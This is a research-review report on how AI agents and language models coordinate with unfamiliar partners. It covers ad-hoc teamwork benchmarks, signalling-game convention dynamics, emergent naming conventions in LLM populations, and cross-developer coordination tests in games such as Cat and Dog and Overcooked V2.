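Every method does almost perfectly with the last partner, because that partner adapts to the agent. The partners in the other rows test whether the agent can adapt, and agents trained with self-play partners often fail with them. Fictitious Co-Play used 12 training partners, three times as many as PopGen, but they came from the same self-play runs and favoured the same landmarks.

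PopGen's lead over CoMeDi is less certain. PopGen averaged 1.70 over all four partners and CoMeDi averaged 1.56, but results varied widely between runs. PopGen's two scores of 1.60 each have a standard error of 0.40, which is what one would get if four trained agents always met the partner and the fifth never did. In that case, a developer who trained only one agent could have ended up with one that never met the partner.

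In the original Overcooked, PopGen agents averaged 121 points with the four test partners and CoMeDi agents averaged 86, but CoMeDi agents did better with two of the four. Teiletche and colleagues varied the number of different behaviours in the training population. With only one or two behaviours, every agent failed completely with at least one test partner. The average score with the most difficult partner rose to up to 39 with three or more, and the average over all partners levelled off after four. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) also found a strong correlation between population size and success with new partners, but Fictitious Co-Play's results show that extra partners help little if they behave alike.

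### Do the agents really adapt?

*JaxAHT* (2026) compared the main methods on two versions of a food-gathering game, two Overcooked kitchens and a small version of Hanabi. The researchers tried up to 140 settings for each method on each task and gave competing methods equal amounts of training. No method was best on every task. Fictitious Co-Play was among the three strongest overall, although researchers had designed several of its competitors to overcome its weaknesses.

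The study also tested whether agents do better with a separate component that models their partner. The better of two such methods clearly improved scores in Overcooked, where an agent should fetch onions if its partner serves dishes, and vice versa. Neither method helped in food gathering, and both lowered scores in Hanabi. The researchers suggest that a network with a memory can often learn enough about its partner without such a component, which may then interfere with learning the game.

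Another result supports training with many partners. The researchers trained an agent with each test partner alone to estimate the best possible score with that partner. Agents trained with a varied population sometimes scored higher with the same partner, apparently because some partners are hard to learn from on their own.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much less adaptation in sequence models, a different kind of agent that reads a record of past play and predicts the next action. The researchers trained these models on about 150 million steps of Overcooked V2 with 80 partners. One model, Algorithm Distillation, learned from records of other agents improving over many games, so that it might improve in the same way with a new partner. Another, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learned to predict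 what an expert would do next.

The training partners had all learned by reinforcement learning, while the test partners all followed hand-written rules. The first model averaged 8.1 points with the test partners. The second averaged 7.4, the same as an agent that acted at random. Scores did not rise over 100 games with the same partner. Longer records, larger networks and information about the partner's actions did not consistently improve results.

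Scores varied widely between partners, which these averages don't show. The most self-sufficient partners could cook alone, and in four of the six kitchens the random agent earned between 35 and 40 points with them. In one of the harder kitchens, where the least self-sufficient partners needed real help, the two models scored −18.0 and −23.4, while the random agent scored 0. The game deducts points for wrong deliveries, so a model that confidently acts on a wrong idea of its partner can do worse than an agent that achieves nothing. This resembles the case of the robot that kept right against an alternating partner.

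An unfamiliar environment also makes coordination harder. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) notes that researchers usually train and test population methods in the same environment. When Jing and colleagues changed both the partner and the kitchen, their two models averaged 2.6 and 6.9 points, below the random agent's 8.0.

### Who made the test partners?

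An agent can look adaptable because its test partners resemble the ones it trained with. In the *JaxAHT* comparison, a method called COLE was often the weakest overall but did best with partners from ordinary self-play, probably because it had trained with similar partners. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that the teammates in this field have mostly been simple hand-written programs or trained agents that no longer learn. Few come from outside the research team. *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (2026), for example, tests robots with teammates trained by the same researchers, each with a different algorithm.

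| Study | Where the test partners came from |
|---|---|
| Barrett and Stone | RoboCup teams by other developers |
| *JaxAHT* | The researchers' own training runs, hand-written programs (the Hanabi ones based on other people's designs) and models based on human play |
| Teiletche and colleagues | Programs that the researchers wrote before the experiment and kept from the language models |
| Jing and colleagues | Programs that the researchers wrote to differ from the training partners |
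| *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming* | The researchers' own training runs |

The oldest study in the table therefore comes closest to pairing products from different companies. The newer tests are still demanding, because a hand-written program can differ greatly from anything in training, as Jing and colleagues found. But a research team that writes four partners for a game will include only the habits it thinks of, and a company's product may have others that nobody outside the company would expect.

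These tests are easier in one respect because the partners cannot learn. Jing and colleagues kept each partner's policy fixed to measure one agent's adaptation without the other adapting too. Two companies that each sell an adaptive agent would face the harder case, in which both agents may keep switching in response to each other.

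## How do signalling conventions evolve, and do separate populations reach the same one?

Two adaptive robots may keep switching in response to each other, but in a large group each robot meets many partners, and a habit that happens to work can spread. A hospital's robots might therefore develop a convention as they work, without being given one. The robots in another hospital might develop a different one.

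Researchers have mostly studied this process with signals. Suppose one robot can see whether the lift is working, and a second robot further away cannot. The first robot flashes a red or blue light, and the second then chooses the lift or the ramp. Both earn 1 point if the second robot chooses the lift when it works or the ramp when it doesn't, and 0 otherwise. Neither colour means anything at the start.

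Lewis introduced games of this kind in *Convention*. This one has two states (lift working or broken), two signals and two acts. In one perfect code, red means "working" and blue means "broken". In the other, the meanings are swapped, so the choice between the two codes is a tie.

The robots can also fail to communicate at all. If the sender flashes the same colour whatever it sees, the receiver gains nothing by looking at the light, and if the receiver ignores the light, the sender gains nothing by matching the colour to what it sees. When both behave this way and the two states are equally likely, the pair is right half the time, and neither robot can improve on this alone.

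### How chance successes turn into a code

*Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) studies a simple kind of learner. The sender has one urn for "working" and one for "broken", each holding one red and one blue ball. The receiver has one urn for each colour, each holding one "lift" ball and one "ramp" ball. In each round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the state it sees and flashes that colour. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that colour and goes to the lift or the ramp, whichever is on the ball. Both then put their balls back and, if they succeeded, each adds another of the same kind.

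At first, each robot is equally likely to choose either option. Suppose the first success comes when the lift is broken, the sender flashes blue and the receiver takes the ramp. The sender's "broken" urn now holds two blue balls and one red, and the receiver's "blue" urn holds two ramp balls and one lift ball. The next time the lift is broken, the robots succeed with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 61%.

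The same accident affects what happens when the lift is working. The receiver now goes to the lift only one time in three after seeing blue, but still half the time after seeing red. The probability of a success with red is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and with blue it is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The next success in this state will probably strengthen red, which fits the code that the first success began.

Argiento and colleagues proved that the share of successful rounds approaches 100% with probability 1, and that each of the two codes emerges half the time. A central step in the proof compares the proportions in which the sender uses the colours in the two states. The light carries no information if these proportions are equal, but once they differ, further rounds on average increase the difference, whichever direction it is in.

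The other standard model describes a population instead of a pair. In replicator dynamics, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population's average. If xᵢ is the share of agents that use strategy i, fᵢ is what they earn and f̄ is the average, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

This could describe a hospital that gradually replaces its less successful robot software with copies of its more successful software. Suppose a share p of the robots uses one perfect code, both for sending and for reading, and the rest use the other. Robots that meet at random earn p with the first code and 1 − p with the second, so the equation becomes

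dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

If p is above one half, it rises to 1, and if it is below, it falls to 0. An even split is an unstable equilibrium, so any small disturbance pushes p towards 0 or 1. In a version with separate generations, each code's next share is proportional to its current share times its payoff, which squares the ratio between the two shares every generation. If a population starts at 51 to 49, more than 99% of it uses the same code after seven generations.

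The full game also includes strategies that ignore the state or the signal. *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) reports that the philosopher Brian Skyrms simulated this game with both replicator dynamics and urn learning. When the states were equally likely, every run ended in a perfect code. In 2007 Simon Huttegger proved this for replicator dynamics, except for exceptional starting points such as an exact balance.

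### How populations get stuck

Perfect signalling is no longer assured if one state is more common. Suppose the lift works 90% of the time. A receiver that always goes to the lift is right 90% of the time without looking at the light. Taking the ramp on seeing blue is better only if most blue flashes come from a broken lift, so senders must be more than nine times as likely to flash blue when the lift is broken as when it works. But while receivers ignore the light, senders gain nothing by signalling this way. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, report that a whole range of starting points leads to receivers ignoring the light.

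Random changes of strategy can free such a population. In a model by Huttegger and colleagues, some senders and receivers switch strategies at random. If both do so at the same rate, the population ends up close to a perfect code from almost any starting point. But if receivers switch too rarely compared with senders, the population can still settle into a state where nearly all receivers ignore the signal.

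With three or more states, a population can get stuck with an imperfect convention even if all states are equally likely. In an example from Barrett and Zollman, the sender flashes red in states 1 and 2, and either blue or green in state 3. The receiver guesses between states 1 and 2 when it sees red, and reads both blue and green as state 3, so the pair succeeds two thirds of the time.

Agents would do better if they kept green for state 3 and used blue for state 2. But a sender that makes this change alone succeeds only half the time, because receivers still read blue as state 3. It is right half the time in state 1, never in state 2 and always in state 3. A receiver that starts reading blue as state 2 also does worse, because senders still use blue for state 3. If blue were unused, agents could try out a new meaning for it without doing worse, but here every signal is already in use.

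Pawlowitsch (2008), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system*, showed that replicator dynamics can trap populations in this way, with two signals for one state or one signal for two. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that urn learning can also end, with positive probability, in any code whose states and signals fall into separate groups, each with only one state or only one signal. When one signal stands for k equally likely states, the receiver is right 1/k of the time, so each group contributes as much as one state that is always understood. A code with five states and four such groups therefore succeeds 80% of the time.

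Barrett and Zollman report how often urn learning fell short in simulations, with 1,000 runs of a million rounds for each size of game:

| States and signals | Runs that failed to reach a near-perfect code |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 21.9% |
| 8 | 59.4% |

The failed runs still did much better than chance. With three states they approached a success rate of about two thirds, and with four states about three quarters.

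Agents that can unlearn a habit do better. When Barrett and Zollman added two balls after a success and removed one after a failure, the share of eight-state runs in the highest band of success rose from 41% to 89%. Small populations may also escape imperfect codes more easily, because a new strategy can spread through the whole group by chance. Huttegger and colleagues describe a proof by Pawlowitsch for finite populations in which payoffs have only a weak effect on which strategies spread. A mutant that is neither better nor worse than the rest takes over a population of N agents with probability 1/N. Some mutant has a better chance than 1/N of replacing any given imperfect code, but no mutant has a better chance than 1/N of replacing a perfect one.

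### How well two separate populations understand each other

None of these remedies affects which perfect code a population reaches. With n states and n signals, there are n! perfect codes, because the first state can take any of n signals, the second any of the remaining n − 1, and so on. If two populations each settle on one of these codes at random, they share the whole code with probability 1/n!.

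Two separate populations may still agree on some signals. When a sender from the first population signals a state, that signal is equally likely to stand for any of the n states in the second population's code, so a receiver from the second population is right with probability 1/n. Across all n states, the two populations therefore agree on an average of exactly one, however large n is.

| States and signals | Possible perfect codes | Chance of sharing the whole code | Average share of messages understood | Chance that no message is understood |
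|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 6 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 24 | 1 in 24 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 8 | 40,320 | 1 in 40,320 | 12.5% | 37% |

A receiver that ignored the signal and guessed would also be right 1/n of the time. So when members of two populations first meet, a code that works perfectly within one population does no better on average than guessing. The same is true of imperfect codes, because randomly relabelling the signals destroys any information they carried.

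Full agreement becomes even less likely as the number of populations grows. With only two signals, ten separate populations all reach the same code with probability 1/2⁹, or one in 512.

These figures assume that nothing favours one code over another. If every developer associated red lights with danger and built that association into their robots, most populations would probably use red for "broken". The figures also describe a first meeting. After that, a receiver that learns whether it was right can work out the other population's code, as with the partners in the previous section.

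### Visible differences as tie-breakers

Populations can also evolve rules for splitting problems if the agents can see some difference between them. The difference need not affect the payoffs. In 1976 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker analysed contests between animals, such as two males that want the same territory. A population can avoid costly fights if the owner, the animal that was there first, stays and the newcomer retreats. This works even if the owner is no stronger and values the territory no more. In that case, a rule that the owner retreats would be just as stable.

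The robots at the narrow gap could use a similar rule and let the first to arrive enter first. If they arrive at exactly the same moment, they need another difference between them to decide which one enters.

The robots' makers could provide one. Suppose the robot that enters first earns 2, the robot that waits earns 1, and both earn 0 if they both enter or both wait. If robots from makers A and B ignore each other's brand, in the stable outcome each enters two thirds of the time. Like the diners who prefer different restaurants, they earn 2/3 on average. Now suppose they can see the brand, and A's robots happen to enter slightly more than two thirds of the time. B's robots then do better by waiting. As they wait more, A's robots do better by entering, so a small chance difference grows into the rule "A goes first".

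Under this rule, A's robots earn 2 in every such meeting and B's earn 1. A robot from B that tried to enter first would collide and earn 0, so it has no reason to break the rule. The 1 it earns by following the rule is also more than the 2/3 it would get without any rule. The rule can therefore last indefinitely, although it began by chance and always favours the same side. A rule based on arrival order is fairer if every robot is sometimes first and sometimes second.

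The philosopher Cailin O'Connor develops this argument for people in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019). She uses evolutionary models to show how groups can come to use social categories such as gender to decide who does what. These categories help people coordinate even if the categories are unrelated to ability, and the resulting division can leave people in one category permanently worse off.

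Two robots from the same maker can't use brand to decide which goes first. Brand conventions can also differ between hospitals, because "B goes first" is as stable as "A goes first" and may have evolved elsewhere. If a robot from B moves from a hospital where B goes first to one where A does, it will enter the gap at the same time as a robot from A and collide with it.

### Conventions in populations of language models

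Language models have associations from their training, so they may favour some options in these games from the start. Three recent studies tested what conventions groups of language models form. The studies used matching problems instead of signalling games, but the question is still which of several equally good options a population settles on.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, created populations of 24 copies of one model. At each step, two randomly chosen copies each picked one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw a record of its last five encounters, but its instructions did not mention a wider population. The researchers shuffled the list of names for each copy every time, so that copies could not coordinate by list position.

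Each population used a single model, either one of three Llama models from Meta or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With all four models, the agents in each population came to agree on a single name. All but the oldest model's populations had a convention by the fifteenth round, where a round is as many encounters as there are agents. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won far more often than others, and the most frequent winners differed between models. If the letters had been interchangeable, each would have won about one run in ten. When the list contained the whole alphabet, populations always settled on "A", because individual copies already tended to choose it.

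A preference could also emerge from the interaction itself. In a game with only two names, Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 at first chose each about half the time. They repeated their choice after 99.4% of matches and switched after 97.3% of mismatches.

By the third encounter, the copies no longer treated the names alike. A copy that had failed to match with M and then with Q returned to M with probability 85%, but one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q with probability only 45%. Differences like this made M the usual convention.

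Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, asked how this bias depends on population size. They used the same payoffs and memory length, but with eleven pairs of words, many of which carry social meaning. To simulate large populations with less computation, they recorded each model's probability of choosing each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five encounters. Simulated agents then drew their choices from these probabilities.

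Larger populations were more predictable. The table shows results for copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African". If c is the share of runs at a given population size that settle on "African", two separate populations of that size agree with probability c² + (1 − c)².

| Agents in the population | Runs that settle on "African" | Chance that two separate populations agree |
|---|---|---|
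| 3 | 59.9% | 52% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 60% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

Flint and colleagues found a threshold population size for each model and pair of words, above which every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. The threshold ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000. In small populations, early chance events can lead the agents to settle on either word, but in large ones these events average out and a slight bias toward one word decides the outcome. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that a convention reached above the threshold should not count as a norm, because repeated runs no longer produce different ones.

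Two large populations of the same model can therefore reach the same convention without any contact, but populations of different models may settle on different ones. With the words "her" and "his", populations of Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". Of the six possible pairings of these four models, only two would share a convention. The individual models had almost identical preferences before they interacted, so testing single agents would not have revealed the difference.

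Agents could see the whole group in the third study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2026 under a slightly different title. Each agent started with one of two meaningless opinions, and the group was evenly divided. At each step, one agent saw a list of everyone else's opinions and chose its own again. It had no memory and no reward or instruction to agree. The researchers tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, with one model per group.

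In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Let m be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. When β = 0, the agent chooses at random. The formula explains why large groups find it harder to agree. When everybody else holds one opinion, an agent picks the other with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N, about Ne^(−2β) agents will differ from the majority at any time, and that number is less than one only if β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N. This threshold is about 2 for a group of 50 and about 3.5 for a group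 of 1,000.

For most models, β also fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement becomes impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the more capable of them generally did better.

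The researchers repeatedly swapped the names of the two opinions at random, so a model's preference for a letter could not decide the outcome. Each opinion was therefore equally likely to win, and two separate groups would agree only half the time. Flint and colleagues' large populations reached the same answer because they still had this kind of bias.

The order of a list can have the same effect as a favourite letter. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) ran a naming game with ten names. For five models, the agents matched in each of the first twenty encounters, always by choosing the first name in the list. Such agents don't need time to develop a convention, as long as their lists are in the same order.

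### When settled groups meet

None of the three studies mixed models in one population or had two settled groups meet. The replicator equation gives a first idea of what might happen if two groups with different codes started working together. Suppose that members of one group have a share h of their encounters with their own group and, in the worst case, that the two codes have no signal in common. A member that keeps its code earns h, and one that adopts the other group's code earns 1 − h. A member should therefore switch only if more than half its encounters are with the other group.

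If everybody meets at random, the smaller group adopts the larger group's code. If both groups mostly meet their own members, both codes survive. But if both mostly meet outsiders, as when one maker's robots send signals mainly to another's, each group has a reason to adopt the other's code. If both switch at once, they have exchanged codes and still misunderstand each other. This is a splitting problem between groups, because exactly one of them must switch.

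Agents that can choose their partners do not all have to adopt the same code. *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022) studied signalling games in which the network of contacts changes over time. In populations that mix at random, one of the two perfect codes takes over. In the changing networks, agents with different but complementary strategies could link up and form stable groups.

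Some language models adapt more readily than others. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed different models in one population, which came close to testing what happens when groups that have each settled on a convention meet. Each population had 24 agents and used meaningless five-letter labels. Each agent started with 20 copies of its own model's label filling its memory. In each encounter, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory in place of the oldest one. The instructions did not mention agreement as a goal.

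Most of these populations mixed a large, a medium and a small model from the same family. In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often. When a population had two models in equal numbers, the larger model's label won in 67% of runs for GPT-5, 81% for Claude 5, 67% for Gemma 4 and 83% for Qwen 3.5.

Minegishi and colleagues explain this with a version of the replicator equation in which each model's label has a weight w, reflecting how consistently the model repeats the majority label in its memory. If x is a label's share of what the agents say, the first of two labels spreads when w₁x₁ is greater than w₂x₂, so a label that starts in the minority can win if its weight is large enough. They estimated weights of 3.44 for the largest Gemma 4 model and 2.52 for the smallest. By this equation, the larger model's label should tend to win if it starts with more than about 42%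 of what the agents say. The equation is approximate, since its predictions for individual rounds had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured changes.

One experiment mixed Google's Gemma 4 31B with two Qwen models from Alibaba, all of similar size. The population could settle on a common label, but which model's label won was hard to predict. The three models' labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, close to the one third expected by chance. The experiment tested only this combination of models, and the agents exchanged nothing but labels.

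*KoAGE* (2026), a study of how models coin new Korean words, let agents talk more freely. Its mixed communities of four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, formed 31 shared names in 32 sessions. Those two models proposed 25 of the 31. The test was lenient, since a name counted as shared if at least two agents gave it at the end.

A group of agents that never changes its convention can impose it on the rest of the population. Ashery and colleagues took populations that had settled on one name and added agents that always used the other. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on whether the population had settled on the name that model favoured. In the 2026 benchmark, two models switched conventions at 20%, five needed at least 30%, and two did not switch at any share tested.

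Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes a follow-up study by De Marzo and others in which a few stubborn agents turned a population towards an opinion its members had not favoured. The other agents kept the new opinion after the researchers removed the stubborn ones, because each now saw that the majority held it.

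## Do language models from different developers choose compatibly?

A population of agents may need many encounters to settle on a convention, and language models from different companies often have too few. For example, some programming tools already divide one job among models from several providers, which have to produce compatible work from the start.

Two papers from November 2026, by overlapping teams at the University of Oxford, reach different conclusions about how well language models coordinate. Hayler and colleagues found that models such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 often fail to coordinate in very small games. Chirra and colleagues found that newer models write programs that work well with other models' programs in Overcooked V2 and Yokai.

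Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of agent in nine small games. A text agent is a language model that receives a prompt for each action. A code-writing agent writes a program in advance to play the game. The researchers told both kinds to aim for high scores with independently made partners, and also warned the code-writing agents that incompatible conventions often cause failure.

### A sure five points or an unshared code

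Their main test, Cat and Dog, was a version of the cat-and-dog game. As before, Alice sees the animal and Bob guesses what it is. The pair earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too, or end the game and earn 1 point. Instead of guessing, Bob can end the game and earn half a point.

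Removing the wall earns a certain 10 − 5 = 5 points. Using the light earns 10 if Bob reads it as Alice intended and −10 if he reads it the opposite way. If they use the same code with probability q, the light earns an average of 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 points. This exceeds 5 only if q is above three quarters, the same threshold as for the two robots in the corridor. Strangers have no reason to put q above one half, so Alice should remove the wall. If she doesn't, Bob should end the game rather than guess.

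In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini acknowledged in its written reasoning that neither code was better, but chose "on" for cat because an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 reasoned that "on" naturally meant dog, since turning on a light is like giving a warning, and never considered ending the game.

Some text agents had no code for signalling which animal they saw. Hayler and colleagues put each model in the same position 100 times and recorded its choices. When playing Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and a small Ministral model turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so even a partner who knew their habits could have learned nothing from the light.

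The researchers also told the models that their partner was a copy of the same model. A model with a consistent idea of the natural code could then have used it to earn 10 points. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals.

The code-writing agents were more consistent, but this did not help them coordinate with other models. The table shows average scores in Cat and Dog, based on six programs per model.

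| Model that wrote the program | With itself | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

The middle column is based on only three pairings per model, so its extreme values may be due to chance. Gemini's programs were almost perfectly compatible with each other, as were GPT's, but both models' programs lost points on average when paired with programs by other models. A developer who tested only separate runs of one of these models would have seen no problem.

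### When names and orderings help

Many of the programs tried to break the tie by ordering the animals and the signals. "Cat" comes before "dog" in the alphabet, so a program can pair the cat with the first signal and the dog with the second. But some programs put "on" before "off", while others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which reverses the code. Hayler and colleagues add that the order of the animals depends on the language, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

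Alphabetical order worked very well in another game, a variant of Tiny Hanabi. Two players each hold a card numbered 1 or 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees that choice before choosing. They earn 8 points if both choose B, whatever their cards. They can earn 10 if the first player uses A and C to signal the card, and it doesn't matter which letter stands for which number. Programs written by different models averaged 9.5, because nearly all used A for 1 and C for 2. Training methods that can't use the names would earn only 8.

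In the original version of Tiny Hanabi, the payoffs leave no tie because only one code, A for 2 and C for 1, always earns 10. Some programs found it, but others still used alphabetical order, and the average across models fell to 6.5. The programs would have scored higher by always choosing B.

A second way to break a tie can make coordination harder, because the agents must also agree on which one to use. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a game in which one lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the others, and another is marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, but all six of Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the one with the arrow.

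Text agents did much better when signals had a meaning they could reason about. In Hint-Guess, each player holds cards marked with a number and a letter, and one player shows one of their own cards to point to a card in the other's hand. Models from four developers won every game in which the hint matched the target exactly or shared one feature with it. They also won every game in which the guesser had to rule out a card that another hint would have fitted better. They won 92% of the games that required both matching on one shared feature and ruling out a card.

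Code-writing agents did poorly at Hint-Guess. They tended to sort both hands and match cards by position, which works only if the partner sorts and matches the same way. Text agents occasionally made the same kind of mistake. In one game, Grok 4.1 Fast showed a card identical to the target, but GPT-5.4 applied an elaborate convention of its own and picked a different card.

### Does more reasoning help?

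Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models, especially those that reason for longer, are better at detecting that no code is shared. Hayler and colleagues varied reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model writes to itself before it answers. When copies of GPT-5 mini played Cat and Dog together, their average score fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort. With more reasoning, the model more often treated a nonexistent convention as established. Grok 4.1 Fast's average ranged from −0.8 to 1.2 with no clear trend, given a standard error of about 1 point.

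Three newer models removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer. Claude Opus 5 went from 0% of trials at low effort to 74% at high effort, and Grok 4.5 went from 26% to 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 6% to 11%, far below the older GPT-5.2. Size did not guarantee success either. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking relied on the light.

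### A shared text against arbitrary conventions

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose the shared statement of principles described earlier, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. Their short, hand-written version tells the model to reject any action that relies on a signalling code that an equivalent code could replace, or on an assignment of roles that could be flipped.

The text solved the problem for text agents in Cat and Dog. The researchers paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in all 16 ways, including with copies of themselves. Without the text, the average score was 3.3. With worked examples of good coordination in three other games, the average was 4.3, but the increase could be due to chance because each pairing played only five games. With the text, every pairing scored 5 in every game.

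The text can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, agents can use early rounds to learn each other's code. In one of Gemini 3 Pro's programs, Alice signals in the first round and Bob ends that round for half a point. He then learns the right answer, which tells him what the signal meant. They can earn 10 points in each of the remaining nine rounds, for a total of 90.5, compared with 50 for revealing the answer every time. Without the text, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 in the ten-round game and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With it, both earned 50 because they revealed the answer every time, even though they could have known each other's code by the second round instead of guessing it.

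The text helped programs less than it helped text agents. The table gives average scores for programs written by different models. In the third game, hidden wiring connects Alice's buttons to the signals Bob sees, so they cannot base a code on alphabetical order.

| Game | Safe score | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Ten rounds | 50 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
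| Ten rounds with hidden wiring | 50 | 51.2 | 43.7 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 8 | 6.48 | 6.55 |
| Tiny Hanabi with a tie | 8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |

Only Cat and Dog shows a clear gain from the text. In the version of Tiny Hanabi with a tie, the text discouraged the alphabetical code that had been working. In all five games, programs with the text scored less on average than the safe option guarantees. Hayler and colleagues report that the programs responded to the text but often failed to handle unusual situations.

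The researchers also searched for a better text automatically. A language model proposed changes, and the researchers had Grok 4.1 Fast's programs revised to comply with each version, then tested them in Cat and Dog and a game about crossing a fragile bridge. The winning text is about two thirds shorter than the hand-written one. It tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have, and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. It improved Grok's results as a text agent and modestly improved scores between programs written by different models.

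### Programs that newer models write and refine

Chirra and colleagues let code-writing agents test and improve their programs, but only in games between copies. Each model had two hours and the usual coding tools, with no access to the game's source code, the internet or other runs' programs. At the end, the model chose the program it predicted would do best with unfamiliar partners, and that program then played without further help from the model.

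Each model wrote six programs per game. The table shows how programs by the same model scored when playing together in the six standard Overcooked V2 kitchens, alongside the best trained-agent scores from the paper's comparison.

| Kitchen | Best trained agents | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 112 | 174 | 197 | 191 | 196 |
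| Demo Cook Wide | 62 | 162 | 193 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 46 | 129 | 130 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 83 | 133 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time Simple | 7 | 155 | 168 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time Wide | 23 | 202 | 120 | 177 | 218 |

In all six kitchens, only one cook can see which dish to make, but it can share this information without a code. The Grounded Coordination kitchens have a button that displays the recipe to the other cook for 5 points. In the Demo Cook kitchens, the informed cook can put the first ingredient in the pot, and its partner can add more of the same.

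The Test-time kitchens are harder because the informed cook has to signal by standing in a certain place or putting objects on counters, and these signals have no preset meaning. The cooks have to work out a code during the game, using the 20 points they gain for each correct delivery and lose for each wrong one. Other-play agents averaged −3 in Test-time Simple, while Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 172.

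In one program by Fable, the cook that can't see the recipe considers 17 explanations of its partner's signals, including that they mean nothing. After each delivery, it gives more weight to the explanations that fit the result. The partner, which can see the recipe, doesn't change what its signals mean, so only one cook has to adapt.

Some programs adapt in both roles. In one by GPT-6 Astra, the informed cook puts a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient its partner adds. It reuses signals that worked and tries new ones if nothing happens. The other cook treats a change of signal during cooking as a correction. Two agents that adapt to each other can keep switching forever. To guard against this, one of Fable's programs waits 20 steps before it gives up on a signal that gets no response, and it changes its signaling code at most four times per game.

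Yokai gave similar results. With nine cards and perfect memory, Astra's programs scored 7.3 with each other and Fable's scored 7.0, compared with 4.8 for other-play. With sixteen cards, both models' programs scored 8.0, while agents trained with a standard self-play algorithm scored zero even with their own partners. In Hanabi, however, the best of the trained agents still scored higher with each other than the programs did.

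Programs written by different models also worked well together. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable made the strongest pair. However, the paper's ranking of how well models work with other models covers only seven, all from these two companies.

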